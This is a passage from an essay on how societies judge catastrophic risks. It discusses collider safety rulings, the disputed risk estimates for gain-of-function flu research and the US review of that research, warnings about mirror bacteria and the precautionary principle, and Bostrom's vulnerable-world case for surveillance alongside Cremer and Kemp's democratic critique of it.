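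A more worrying decision came earlier, in the 1940s, when scientists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. He seems to have thought he was entitled to set this limit himself. About 2.3 billion people were then alive, so a three-in-a-million chance meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The physicist Hans Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the three-in-a-million figure "off the top of his head", and that it was far too large.

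Kent wants society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and to bring in experts with no stake in it well before it starts. Ord and colleagues suggest dividing the experts into two teams, one to assess the risk and the other to argue that the experiment is dangerous. The second proposal seems more practical for particle physics, since it gives some experts a professional interest in finding flaws instead of requiring experts who have no stake. Neither proposal specifies how much risk the public should accept, and physicists have no special expertise in that.

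### Judges and the end of the world

In March 2008 Wagner, who had been involved in the RHIC dispute, and the Spanish writer Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop the LHC. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* reports that a federal judge dismissed the case that September because American courts had no jurisdiction over the machine. A later ruling added that the plaintiffs had not shown a "credible threat of harm" (Zyga, 2010, *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*). CERN also has legal immunity in its host countries, and when Johnson wrote, no court had ruled on whether the LHC was safe.

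Johnson thinks a court that reached the question would have found its usual methods inadequate. An American judge deciding whether to halt something temporarily weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer. If the harm on one side is the loss of the planet, almost any chance of winning is enough. In this legal version of fanaticism, a crank could stop any experiment by describing a large enough disaster. If the judge instead demands good evidence first, she has to settle a dispute in theoretical physics. Johnson proposes that the judge examine how the experts reached their conclusion. She can ask whether the underlying theory might be defective, whether the work might contain errors, and whether bias or credulity might have affected it. A judge can assess these weaknesses, which also matter in Ord and colleagues' formula, even if she can't do the calculations.

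Germany's Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), came closest to addressing the substance. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, feared that the Earth might have less than five years left. She wanted the German government to press CERN to limit the LHC to energies that older accelerators had already used, at least until observations had disproved the danger.

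The court accepted much of her reasoning. It held that the greater the potential harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and that scientists must be able to rule out an apocalyptic outcome for practical purposes before an experiment goes ahead. But it refused to hear her complaint because she had not given a coherent account of how the disaster would happen. The court said the state must gather the evidence and assess the risk responsibly, but need not disprove every warning. Once the state has done this, a court cannot settle a scientific controversy in its place. Even the minority of scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. A later German ruling, quoted in Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, relied on CERN's own safety reports.

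The court's approach resembles Rawls's, since it lets the government rely on science that is not seriously in dispute and puts the burden of proof on those who dispute it. It also prevents Johnson's crank from winning merely by predicting a worse catastrophe. In the court's view, all citizens must bear the risk that remains after a proper assessment, in exchange for living in a scientific society.

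Ord and colleagues' argument fits badly into this scheme. They point out that careful experts make mistakes at a rate we can roughly measure, which is not a speculative chain of events that the government can dismiss as a prophecy. If their formula is right, nearly all of the danger is in the residual risk that the court tells citizens to accept. Some of that risk is unavoidable, because any research into the unknown could go wrong in ways nobody has thought of. But a second team of physicists could have removed part of it at little cost by looking for errors before the machine started, and it is harder to see why citizens should have to bear that part.

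## Research on dangerous pathogens: competing estimates and a public review

Laboratory workers sometimes catch the diseases they study, and governments keep records of these infections. Those records ought to make the risk of research on dangerous viruses easier to estimate than the risk that an accelerator will damage the planet, which has never been observed. In 2012 two teams, one of them led by the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, published experiments in which they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human flu. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to cause a human pandemic, but critics feared that the experiments might cause one.

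Gain-of-function research makes a pathogen spread more easily or do more harm. The danger is a global catastrophic risk rather than an existential one, because most of humanity would survive even under the highest estimate in the dispute. People could take a side without first deciding how much to value future generations.

### Two estimates that differ by a factor of two billion

The best-known estimate comes from two public health researchers, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, had reported four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about a 0.2 per cent chance of an infection per laboratory each year. Published models suggested a 5 to 60 per cent chance that a worker infected with a transmissible flu virus would start a pandemic.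 Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory works with such a virus.

Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of humanity. Nobody knows how deadly an altered bird flu would be, so Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed it would kill between 1 and 60 per cent of those infected. The upper figure is roughly the death rate among known human cases of H5N1. On these assumptions, a pandemic in a world of seven billion people would kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion. The expected toll is therefore 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. The article first gave the upper end of this range as 1.4 million, and *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) corrected it two months later.

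Records from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases suggest a higher risk. Its staff had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, an annual infection rate of about 1 per cent per full-time worker, which implies a 0.05 to 0.6 per cent chance of a pandemic.

In January 2015, Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that these figures don't account for the precautions at his laboratory in Rotterdam. He calculated that each worker there has at most a three-in-a-trillion chance each year of catching the virus and passing it on. With ten workers, that would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

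Per worker, this is about two billion times lower than the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby derived from the Institute's records. The table breaks down the gap.

| Fouchier's assumption | How many times lower it makes the risk |
|---|---|
| No recorded infection involved a virus, in 70,000 worker-years | About 700 |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs prevent infections | 10 |
| Vaccination prevents infections | About 3 |
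| Antiviral drugs after an exposure prevent infections | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine keeps exposed workers away from other people | 100 |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well among people | 2 |

### How well the assumptions hold up

The first row comes from data, but a record of no infections is compatible with a fairly high risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) point out in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* that the true rate could be as high as three divided by the number of years observed. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that is about 0.15 per cent per year, hardly lower than the rate they had used. Most of the factor of 700 comes from counting people differently. The 70,000 worker-years include everyone with permission to enter a laboratory, however rarely they did so, while the Institute counted hours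 of actual work.

Fouchier admits that nobody has measured how much his equipment and training help, and assumes a factor of ten. Lipsitch and Inglesby call this arbitrary. They also think he counts vaccines and drugs twice, since many of the workers in the original records already had them. He assumes that vaccines and drugs make an infected worker 100 times less infectious, while they believe the figure is only five to eight. They accept that his precautions deserve some credit, and would let impartial assessors decide how much.

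More seriously, Fouchier multiplies the factors as though the precautions could only fail independently. If nobody notices an exposure, the worker gets neither drugs nor quarantine. In three incidents in 2014 at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), infectious material left a secure laboratory because staff wrongly believed it was harmless or free of a dangerous contaminant. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that Fouchier's laboratory makes a mistake like this and someone outside catches the virus. If that infection has a 5 per cent chance of spreading, the chance of a pandemic is one in 20 million a year, more than a thousand times the risk he calculated. Ord and colleagues had found the same weakness in the collider safety reports.

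Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is also uncertain. It spans a factor of 800, and they list several reasons it may be too high, including that most of this work is done in laboratories safer than ordinary level 3. Fouchier adds that infected laboratory workers have rarely passed a disease on to others.

Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, accepted for the sake of argument Fouchier's rate of one infection per million years in each laboratory. Klotz (2015) applied it to 30 laboratories over ten years, which gives a three-in-10,000 chance that someone carries the virus into the community. If there is then a 10 per cent chance of a pandemic that kills 140 million people, the expected toll is 4,200 deaths. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"*, objected that Klotz had not justified how to adjust the numbers for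 safety measures, which he called "the key challenge in this debate". He was right that this is the key challenge, but he had not justified his own adjustments either.

### When a lower risk means a lower benefit

Fouchier argues that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people, and might be much less deadly. Earlier, he called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and supporters defended the research by saying that ferrets show what could happen in humans.

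To illustrate the difficulty, Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that one in four of the altered strains is dangerous to people. The risk is then a quarter of what they estimated, which they still consider exceptionally high. But health officials who use the results to identify threatening strains in nature would pick harmless ones at least three times out of four. The same argument can count against the critics. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid 2016), an ethics paper that the US government commissioned, reports a reply from two microbiologists, Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, that anyone who doubts the benefits because ferrets are a poor guide to humans should doubt the risks as well.

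The size of the benefit matters a great deal. Fouchier notes that natural flu pandemics have occurred about once every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. A large natural risk doesn't excuse an artificial one, as Kent said about asteroids, but research might reduce the natural risk. If it lowered the 3.3 per cent yearly chance of a natural pandemic by one per cent of its value, it would offset a laboratory risk of 0.03 per cent, which is within Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, assuming both pandemics were equally deadly. Lipsitch and Inglesby doubt it would achieve this, and they say the fair comparison is with whatever else the same money could buy, such as safer flu research or better vaccines.

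### The American review

By the time this exchange appeared, the US government had stopped funding the experiments. In 2014 its leading laboratories had reported shipping live anthrax by mistake, finding vials of smallpox that should have been destroyed decades earlier, and contaminating a milder flu strain with H5N1, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts. That October the government paused new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause affected 18 of the more than 250 projects on these viruses at the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

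The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to recommend a policy. Lipsitch and Inglesby submitted their article as a public comment, which appears in NSABB's *Combined Public Comment Nov 2014* (2014). They wanted a numerical estimate because two years of argument without numbers had not settled the question and they did not trust "unquantified and unverifiable assurances that particular laboratories are safe".

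The NIH hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. In January 2016 its lead investigator, Casagrande, presented the results of the eight-month study to the board. The firm had quantified the risk of accidents and, in part, the risk of deliberate misuse (Casagrande 2016, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*). Casagrande had told the board earlier that there was too little data to quantify benefits such as better vaccines and drugs.

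Gryphon also compared work on altered viruses with work on natural ones to estimate how much the alteration adds to the risk. This was a sensible way to avoid the dispute in the journal. If the same people handle both viruses in the same laboratory, their accident rate affects both risks equally, so it's possible to tell which virus is more dangerous without knowing that rate. But a government that knows only that one experiment is ten times as risky as another can't tell whether either is safe enough.

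Other researchers soon wanted an absolute figure. In their 2017 paper *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie take from Gryphon's report a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent yearly chance that an American laboratory accident causes a pandemic. They double this to include misuse, then multiply by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. The result is a 0.016 to 0.8 per cent yearly chance of a pandemic somewhere. Each step is reasonable as a rough guess, but a reader who sees only the final range will not know how much of it is guesswork.

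After the review, Ritterson and Casagrande's *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017) called for research on how laboratory accidents happen. Gryphon had lacked much of the data it needed, but researchers could have collected it, which is not the case for forecasts of extinction. Better records of spills, infections and equipment failures could show whether Fouchier's factor of ten is right, and a government could have them within a few years if it paid for them.

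### What the numbers could not settle

Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University, wrote the ethics paper for the same review. He argued that even with a complete and accurate risk assessment, officials would still have to decide how to weigh lives against liberty or scientific knowledge, how much to count benefits in the distant future, and how much risk to take.

He illustrated the last of these with invented figures. Without the research, there is a 10 per cent chance that H5N1 evolves naturally into a pandemic strain and kills 100 million people, so the expected toll is 10 million deaths. With the research, new drugs or vaccines may limit a natural pandemic to 40 million deaths. But there is a 1 per cent chance that an accident or attack releases an ordinary pandemic strain, and a 0.1 per cent chance that it releases a worse one, which could kill up to 2.5 billion people. The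 expected toll with the research is 9.66 million deaths.

In this example, the research would save an expected 340,000 lives, so a government that goes by expected value should fund it. Under maximin, it should refuse, because the worst outcome with the research is 25 times as bad as the worst outcome without it. Selgelid thinks many people would also refuse, much as they would refuse a bet with a positive expected return if it carried a one-in-six chance of losing their house. He considers maximin too cautious as a general rule, since it rejects enormous benefits whenever the worst case is even slightly worse.

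His example also tests the reliability objection. If the chance of releasing the worse strain were 0.12 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the research would, on average, cause more deaths than it prevented. The experts in the journal disagreed about the risk by a factor of two billion. Even officials who fully accepted expected-value reasoning could not have used estimates like those to decide.

Selgelid proposed eight considerations, including the importance of the research question, the availability of safer methods, and whether the people who bear the risk also benefit. He treated them as matters of degree, so a study could do well on some and badly on others. He thought the policy choice between expected value and caution should reflect citizens' actual attitudes to risk. Rawls's standard instead concerns what citizens could reasonably accept, whatever they prefer. Selgelid's version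 is easier to investigate, since a government can ask people how much risk they would take. But their answers will vary, and he doesn't say how to combine them.

### Whether the numbers crowded out debate

Critics who think that quantification displaces democratic argument can find some support in this review. Klotz had less than a month to read Gryphon's thousand-page report before the comment deadline, so *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz 2015) discusses only one chapter. If a specialist could manage only that much, an ordinary citizen had little chance of contributing. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, had complained that scientists were putting the public at risk while consulting only other scientists, and often only those who studied infectious disease. People in other countries, who would die in the same pandemic, had no vote on American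 funding.

But the review gave ethical argument a formal place. A working paper from NSABB (2015) considered existing policy, the risk assessment, the ethics and the views of interested groups. The National Academies held public meetings in December 2014 and March 2016, and Relman raised questions of justice and public trust at the first. The discussion questions in NSABB's *All Session I Presentations* (2016) invited people to challenge Gryphon's assumptions and say which experiments worried them most. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate*, a commentary from April 2016, found few new ideas at the January meeting except from the ethicists. It also reported that many speakers asked the board for examples of experiments that scientists should or should not do.

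On this evidence, the numbers made it harder to take part in the debate, but they did not replace the ethical discussion. The demand for estimates also helped give that discussion more time, because the government kept the experiments on hold until the review was over. A single case can't show how much broader the debate would have been without the numbers, but Relman's complaint suggests that the public was already missing from it before Gryphon started writing.

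### The policy that followed

The board recommended that the government lift the pause once it had a system for reviewing such research. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services published one and lifted the pause. Despite the earlier argument over laboratory-years, the policy defines the pathogens it covers without using numbers. They must be "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent" in humans, and someone must have enhanced at least one of those properties.

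People also disagree about rules stated in words. The philosopher Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, criticised the policy's rule on alternatives to risky experiments for overlooking that a different kind of experiment can serve the same values. For example, researchers might protect people from flu without learning whether a particular strain can spread between mammals. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, had drawn a similar test from the Nuremberg Code, the post-war statement of research ethics, which allows dangerous experiments only if no safer means would bring the same benefit. A reviewer can often apply that test without a precise estimate of the risk of either option.

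The new system soon became less open than the review that produced it. According to *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, a January 2019 report revealed that the department had approved new experiments without telling the public or explaining how it decided. Officials shut out public debate by keeping the decision private, which they could have done with or without a calculation.

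In May 2025 an executive order from President Trump again paused federal funding, this time for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that seeks certain experimental results and could have "significant societal consequences". Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo (2025), in *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research*, explain that the order relies on research institutions' biosafety committees to identify and report such work. The earlier federal review used boards with members from several disciplines, including a bioethicist. All three served on those boards, and they propose a review in several layers to help judge the consequences for society.

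That proposal responds to a gap. A biosafety committee may be good at judging whether a laboratory is secure, but it has no special ability to judge which consequences are significant for everyone else, and its institution may lose money if it finds them significant. The order stops research more firmly than the 2017 policy did, but it leaves the hardest moral judgement to people further from the public.

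### A warning without a probability

In December 2024 the biologist Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Adamala and colleagues argued that it might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. If it spread, it could kill on an enormous scale.

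Nobody has made a mirror organism, and "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated in 2024 that the ability to do so was probably at least a decade away. It recommended that nobody try without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support research with that goal. Some of the scientists who wrote it had previously hoped to create mirror cells themselves, which made the warning more credible.

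The article gave no probability of disaster. It argued from how immune systems and ecosystems work that a catastrophe could not be ruled out. This avoids the false precision of Fouchier's 33 billion years, and readers can dispute each step of the biology without first agreeing on a number. But the recommendation of restraint still came from a group of experts, as Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate had, and leaving out the probability did not bring in the people Relman had found missing from the flu debate.

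### Acting without probabilities

Recommending restraint when nobody can state the odds applies the precautionary principle, the rule that a serious threat can justify protective action before its probability is known. The weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. Hardly anyone disagrees with this, and it would not forbid much. A stronger version forbids any action that might cause serious harm.

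The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything. In an example reported by Selgelid, the principle forbids growing genetically modified crops because they might cause serious harm, but it also forbids going without them because they might prevent a famine. The same problem arises for gain-of-function research, which might start a pandemic but might also help to stop one. Sunstein thinks people find the principle useful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. He prefers a rule that applies only to catastrophes that are likely enough to take seriously. Applying that rule requires at least a rough probability, and somebody has to choose the threshold.

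The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a different answer in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He adapted Rawls's conditions for using maximin, which require that we have no reliable probabilities, care little about what we would gain by taking the risk, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner also required that the feared outcomes be realistic, which excludes disasters that someone has merely imagined.

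Mirror bacteria fit these conditions well. Nobody can estimate the odds, the worst case is unacceptable, and the biological argument makes that case realistic. The benefits of a complete mirror organism are speculative, and scientists can study individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs, without building one. Sunstein's objection has little force here because nobody has described a comparable catastrophe that would result from not making mirror bacteria.

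Gardiner's principle fits gain-of-function research on flu less well. Supporters of the research think it could help prevent a natural pandemic, which would also be an unacceptable outcome, so they don't think we can easily do without its benefits. We can use the principle to decide only if the critics are right that safer research would do as much good. A government can investigate that without knowing how often laboratory workers catch the flu, but it still has to judge what scientists are likely to learn from the experiments.

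The ban on the industrial process is a harder case still. The experts have no reliable probability, and the worst case is the death of everyone. But the firm's workers care a lot about their jobs, and the patients may care even more about the cheaper drug. Gardiner's conditions refer to what "we" can easily give up, and a government cannot assume that the workers and patients would agree that their losses are small. Calling an outcome "realistic" also requires a judgement of probability, though a much less demanding one than "one in a thousand". Officials would have to explain how the process could kill everyone, and critics could examine that explanation, before anyone asked the workers or the patients to give up anything.

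## Bostrom's case for global surveillance and the call to democratise risk research

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria asked a few laboratories to hold back. Such a request is enough only while the dangerous thing is hard to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that if almost anyone could make it, part of what would protect us is a system that watches everyone on Earth all the time.

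Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and he thinks we have avoided the black ones by luck, because our technology policy has not been especially careful or wise.

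His main example is the atomic bomb. It needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, so only nine states have one. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. The American government might try to ban nuclear physics, but it couldn't explain the ban without giving away the secret, and physics students would work it out. The government might confiscate glass and batteries, but people would probably accept that only after a few cities had been destroyed. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, and the police raid homes and may execute anyone who has the forbidden materials.

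### Why Bostrom turns to policing and world governance

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is our present one, states cannot watch people closely enough to make serious crimes practically impossible, and no reliable authority can make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

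Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, about 1.2 billion today, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Humanity could recover from either. He deliberately sets the threshold below extinction because people might reasonably accept drastic measures to prevent much smaller disasters. Someone who gives no weight to unborn people can therefore still take the argument seriously.

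Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball.

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Constant preventive policing in every country |
| Powerful states gain a strong reason to attack first | Weapons that let the first side to strike escape retaliation | A world authority that can disarm states |
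| Many people each do a little harm for their own benefit | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | A world authority that can make every state enforce limits |
| A technology has a hidden danger | A collider that turns the Earth into strange matter | More caution, if everyone else with the technology is cautious too |

Bostrom first considers some milder remedies. Stopping all technological development is "hardly realistic", and it would count as an existential catastrophe on his definition because humanity would stagnate for ever. Slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones is sensible but may only buy time. Making people less destructive would help surprisingly little. Suppose one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or about 8,000 people worldwide, and the number required to cause devastation is equally likely to fall in any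 tenfold range between one and 8,000. Halving the group would then prevent devastation only if it required more than 4,000 people, which has a probability of about 8 per cent. Bostrom gives 5 to 10 per cent as a plausible figure.

### The High-tech Panopticon

The remaining option is policing, which Bostrom illustrates with a thought experiment called the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people monitor the officers. Bostrom suggests that the cost might fall to about $140 per person a year, or a little over a trillion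 dollars worldwide, and that savings on ordinary crime might cover it.

The names are plainly ironic, but the argument is serious. A government would need many years to build such a system but might have only days or hours to respond to a dangerous discovery. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it would be risky even if nobody meant to turn the key. Designers could lower the risk by requiring several independent bodies to consent before the system runs. He also suggests that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a worse system from being built in a panic.

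A state that refused to take part would endanger all the others. Bostrom writes that if one malicious act could kill billions, a country that declined to monitor its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy would resemble a failed state that harbours terrorists. He adds that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else would suffice.

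The surveillance system would have to be far more accurate than the thought experiment suggests. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few cities the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters in the world, that is 800,000 innocent prisoners, so the system could wrongly accuse at most one person in 10,000. If it wrongly accused one in 1,000, eight million innocent people would be locked up. It would also have to catch nearly every plotter, because in the worst scenarios a single one could cause the catastrophe. Making it sensitive enough to do that would probably produce many more false accusations.

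### How far Bostrom recommends it

Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives us a reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance, but he says explicitly that "we have not settled whether these things would be desirable all-things-considered". He mentions despotism, conformity and the permanent capture of a world government as serious objections, and leaves others to weigh them. For now he suggests modest steps, such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a DNA synthesis machine.

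He also says that the strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, but he gives no probability, writing only that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. That may well be correct, but a person could lack that confidence while thinking the hypothesis 5 per cent likely or 60 per cent likely, and these probabilities would justify very different amounts of surveillance. Our record doesn't settle the probability either, since we could have had a long run without a black ball because there are none or because we have been lucky.

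Bostrom's own standard for ranking disasters may also count against the Panopticon. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance this century that some easily made weapon devastates civilisation, and that humanity would never recover from one in twenty such disasters. The existential risk is then 1 per cent. If the surveillance system has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, which also counts as an existential catastrophe, building it doubles the existential risk even if it stops every attack. Under maxipok, which gives priority to humanity's long-run future, we should therefore not build it. A government that cared only about people now alive might still do so, because the system would save at least 240 million expected lives.

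Rawls's requirement also applies much more clearly to this proposal than to the ban on an industrial process. Rawls applied public reason to constitutional essentials, and a law that put a microphone around every citizen's neck would surely affect those. The government would therefore need to rely on science that is not seriously in dispute. It could do so after an easily made bomb had destroyed several cities, but Bostrom argues that waiting until then may be too late. Before then, the government would have only a hypothesis about an invention that nobody can name.

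### Emergency powers

Critics worry more about the reasoning behind the freedom tags than about the tags themselves. We usually judge an emergency measure by whether it is proportionate to the danger, and if the danger is the loss of everything, any measure looks proportionate. By the arithmetic in Bostrom's 2013 article, cutting extinction risk by one in a hundred million is worth a hundred million lives, so a government could kill 99 million people to achieve it and still claim to have done good. Bostrom does not argue this way about surveillance, and his threshold of 15 per cent keeps the stakes finite. But an official who accepted both this arithmetic and the case for surveillance would have no obvious limit on the measures they could justify.

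Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, develop this objection from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by taking emergency powers and then keep them. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and its provisions still broadly underpinned American surveillance twenty years later. Fear of nuclear war led the country to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons and to surround them with secrecy. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up a telephone and seventy million people would be dead in twenty-five minutes. Cremer and Kemp conclude that these changes made the United States less democratic and not necessarily safer.

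They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the size and severity of the disaster. This is suggestive, but the causation could run the other way. A government may use more emergency powers when it sees a disaster going badly in ways that a measure of severity doesn't capture.

Cremer and Kemp add that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. Bostrom could reply that his system would watch people's hands and not just their telephone records. Their stronger point is that the armies, powerful states and technology companies most likely to create new dangers would often also run the surveillance. Bostrom partly concedes this, saying that domestic surveillance may do nothing to stop states from attacking one another,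 and that the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at controlling their own people.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, explain why such an emergency might never end. They draw on a theory that politicians turn an issue into a matter of security by declaring that it threatens the existence of something valuable and so justifies exceptional measures. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, had proposed treating humankind as the thing to protect, partly because he thought the usual focus on national security could make the danger worse. Hobson and Corry reply that a threat is direct and looming, like an army at the border, whereas a risk is only a condition that makes some future harm possible. The possibility that somebody will one day invent a terrible weapon does not go away, as an army might, so the exceptional measures would have no natural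 end.

They also ask who would speak for humanity. People have committed much violence in the name of humanity and civilisation, often against those they excluded from both. Hobson and Corry fear that, in practice, "a global security elite" acting within the existing hierarchy of states would provide security for all. Bostrom's remark about a dominant superpower shows that this fear is plausible, since a world order that most people had never agreed to would satisfy the hypothesis.

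But ordinary politics has a poor record too. Bostrom points out that both sides in the Cold War knew for decades that they might be annihilated, yet managed only limited disarmament. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, similarly argues that the liberal international order has maintained the nuclear order without dealing with the danger. The nuclear age therefore offers evidence for both sides, since emergency powers outlasted the crises that justified them, and the everyday diplomacy that critics prefer left the weapons in place.

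### Whether bans are a way out

Cremer and Kemp think scholars of existential risk have overlooked a simpler remedy, which is to stop developing the dangerous technologies. They cite weather modification as an example. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention against the hostile use of such techniques seems to have curtailed further research.

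Cremer and Kemp say that Bostrom dismisses this option as unrealistic and catastrophically costly. But in the 2019 article, he says that only about halting technology altogether. He recommends giving up particularly dangerous lines of work, such as a method of enriching uranium with lasers that could make bombs easier to build. Their position here is closer to his than they suggest.

They still differ over how much a ban can do. The convention of 1976 binds governments, which are few and can watch one another to some extent. If people can make a weapon in their kitchens, a government can enforce a ban only by watching them there. Bans therefore work best early, while the research still needs a laboratory, but someone has to recognise the danger in time.

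### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp trace proposals like the Panopticon to a set of values they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines total utilitarianism and strong longtermism with transhumanism, the view that there is value in becoming something more than human. They treat this as an ideal type, so an individual author may hold only part of it. On Bostrom's definition of existential risk, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology, just as it would if it died in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put the two in the same category.

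Cremer and Kemp offer some evidence that few people hold these views. In one survey, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, the 760 who replied had a median age in the early thirties, and 90 per cent were men. Most research on existential risk takes place in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires pay for much of it. As Cremer and Kemp acknowledge, none of this measures what the wider public thinks, but it shows that the people who define the problem are an unusual group.

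Cremer and Kemp argue that values are hard to see once researchers have built them into a definition. Ord defines existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential, and proposes that we first make ourselves safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" about what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that we can't know what to protect until after the reflection. Ord could answer that almost any good future requires us to be alive, so preventing extinction keeps our options open. Cremer and Kemp accept this argument for extinction, but not for the rest of the definition. Someone has to decide whether a permanent return to life without farming is a catastrophe, and people who value equality or freedom above technology may disagree with Ord.

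### Separating extinction from the ethics of extinction

The main remedy in "Democratising Risk" is to split the field into separate inquiries. Scientists would study what could kill a large part of humanity and what could kill all of it. Philosophers would study whether extinction is bad and why, and which kinds of society are worth hoping for. A biologist could then estimate the chance that a pathogen kills everyone without first taking a view on space settlement or the value of unborn people.

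Journalists often report Ord's one in six as the chance of human extinction, though it also covers collapses and dystopias that some people would survive. The proposed division would remove this confusion by requiring him to give separate figures. Readers who disagreed with his idea of a good future could still use the extinction figure.

The separation is less helpful when a government has to act. To decide on the Panopticon, it must weigh the chance of a terrible attack against the chance of a lasting tyranny. Scientists might estimate both chances, but how bad the tyranny would be compared with the attack is a moral question. Cremer and Kemp accept that some overlap is unavoidable and want more people to take part in the moral judgement. They call for researchers from more varied backgrounds, surveys of what people hope for, and citizens' assemblies that would have to approve policies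 before governments adopted them.

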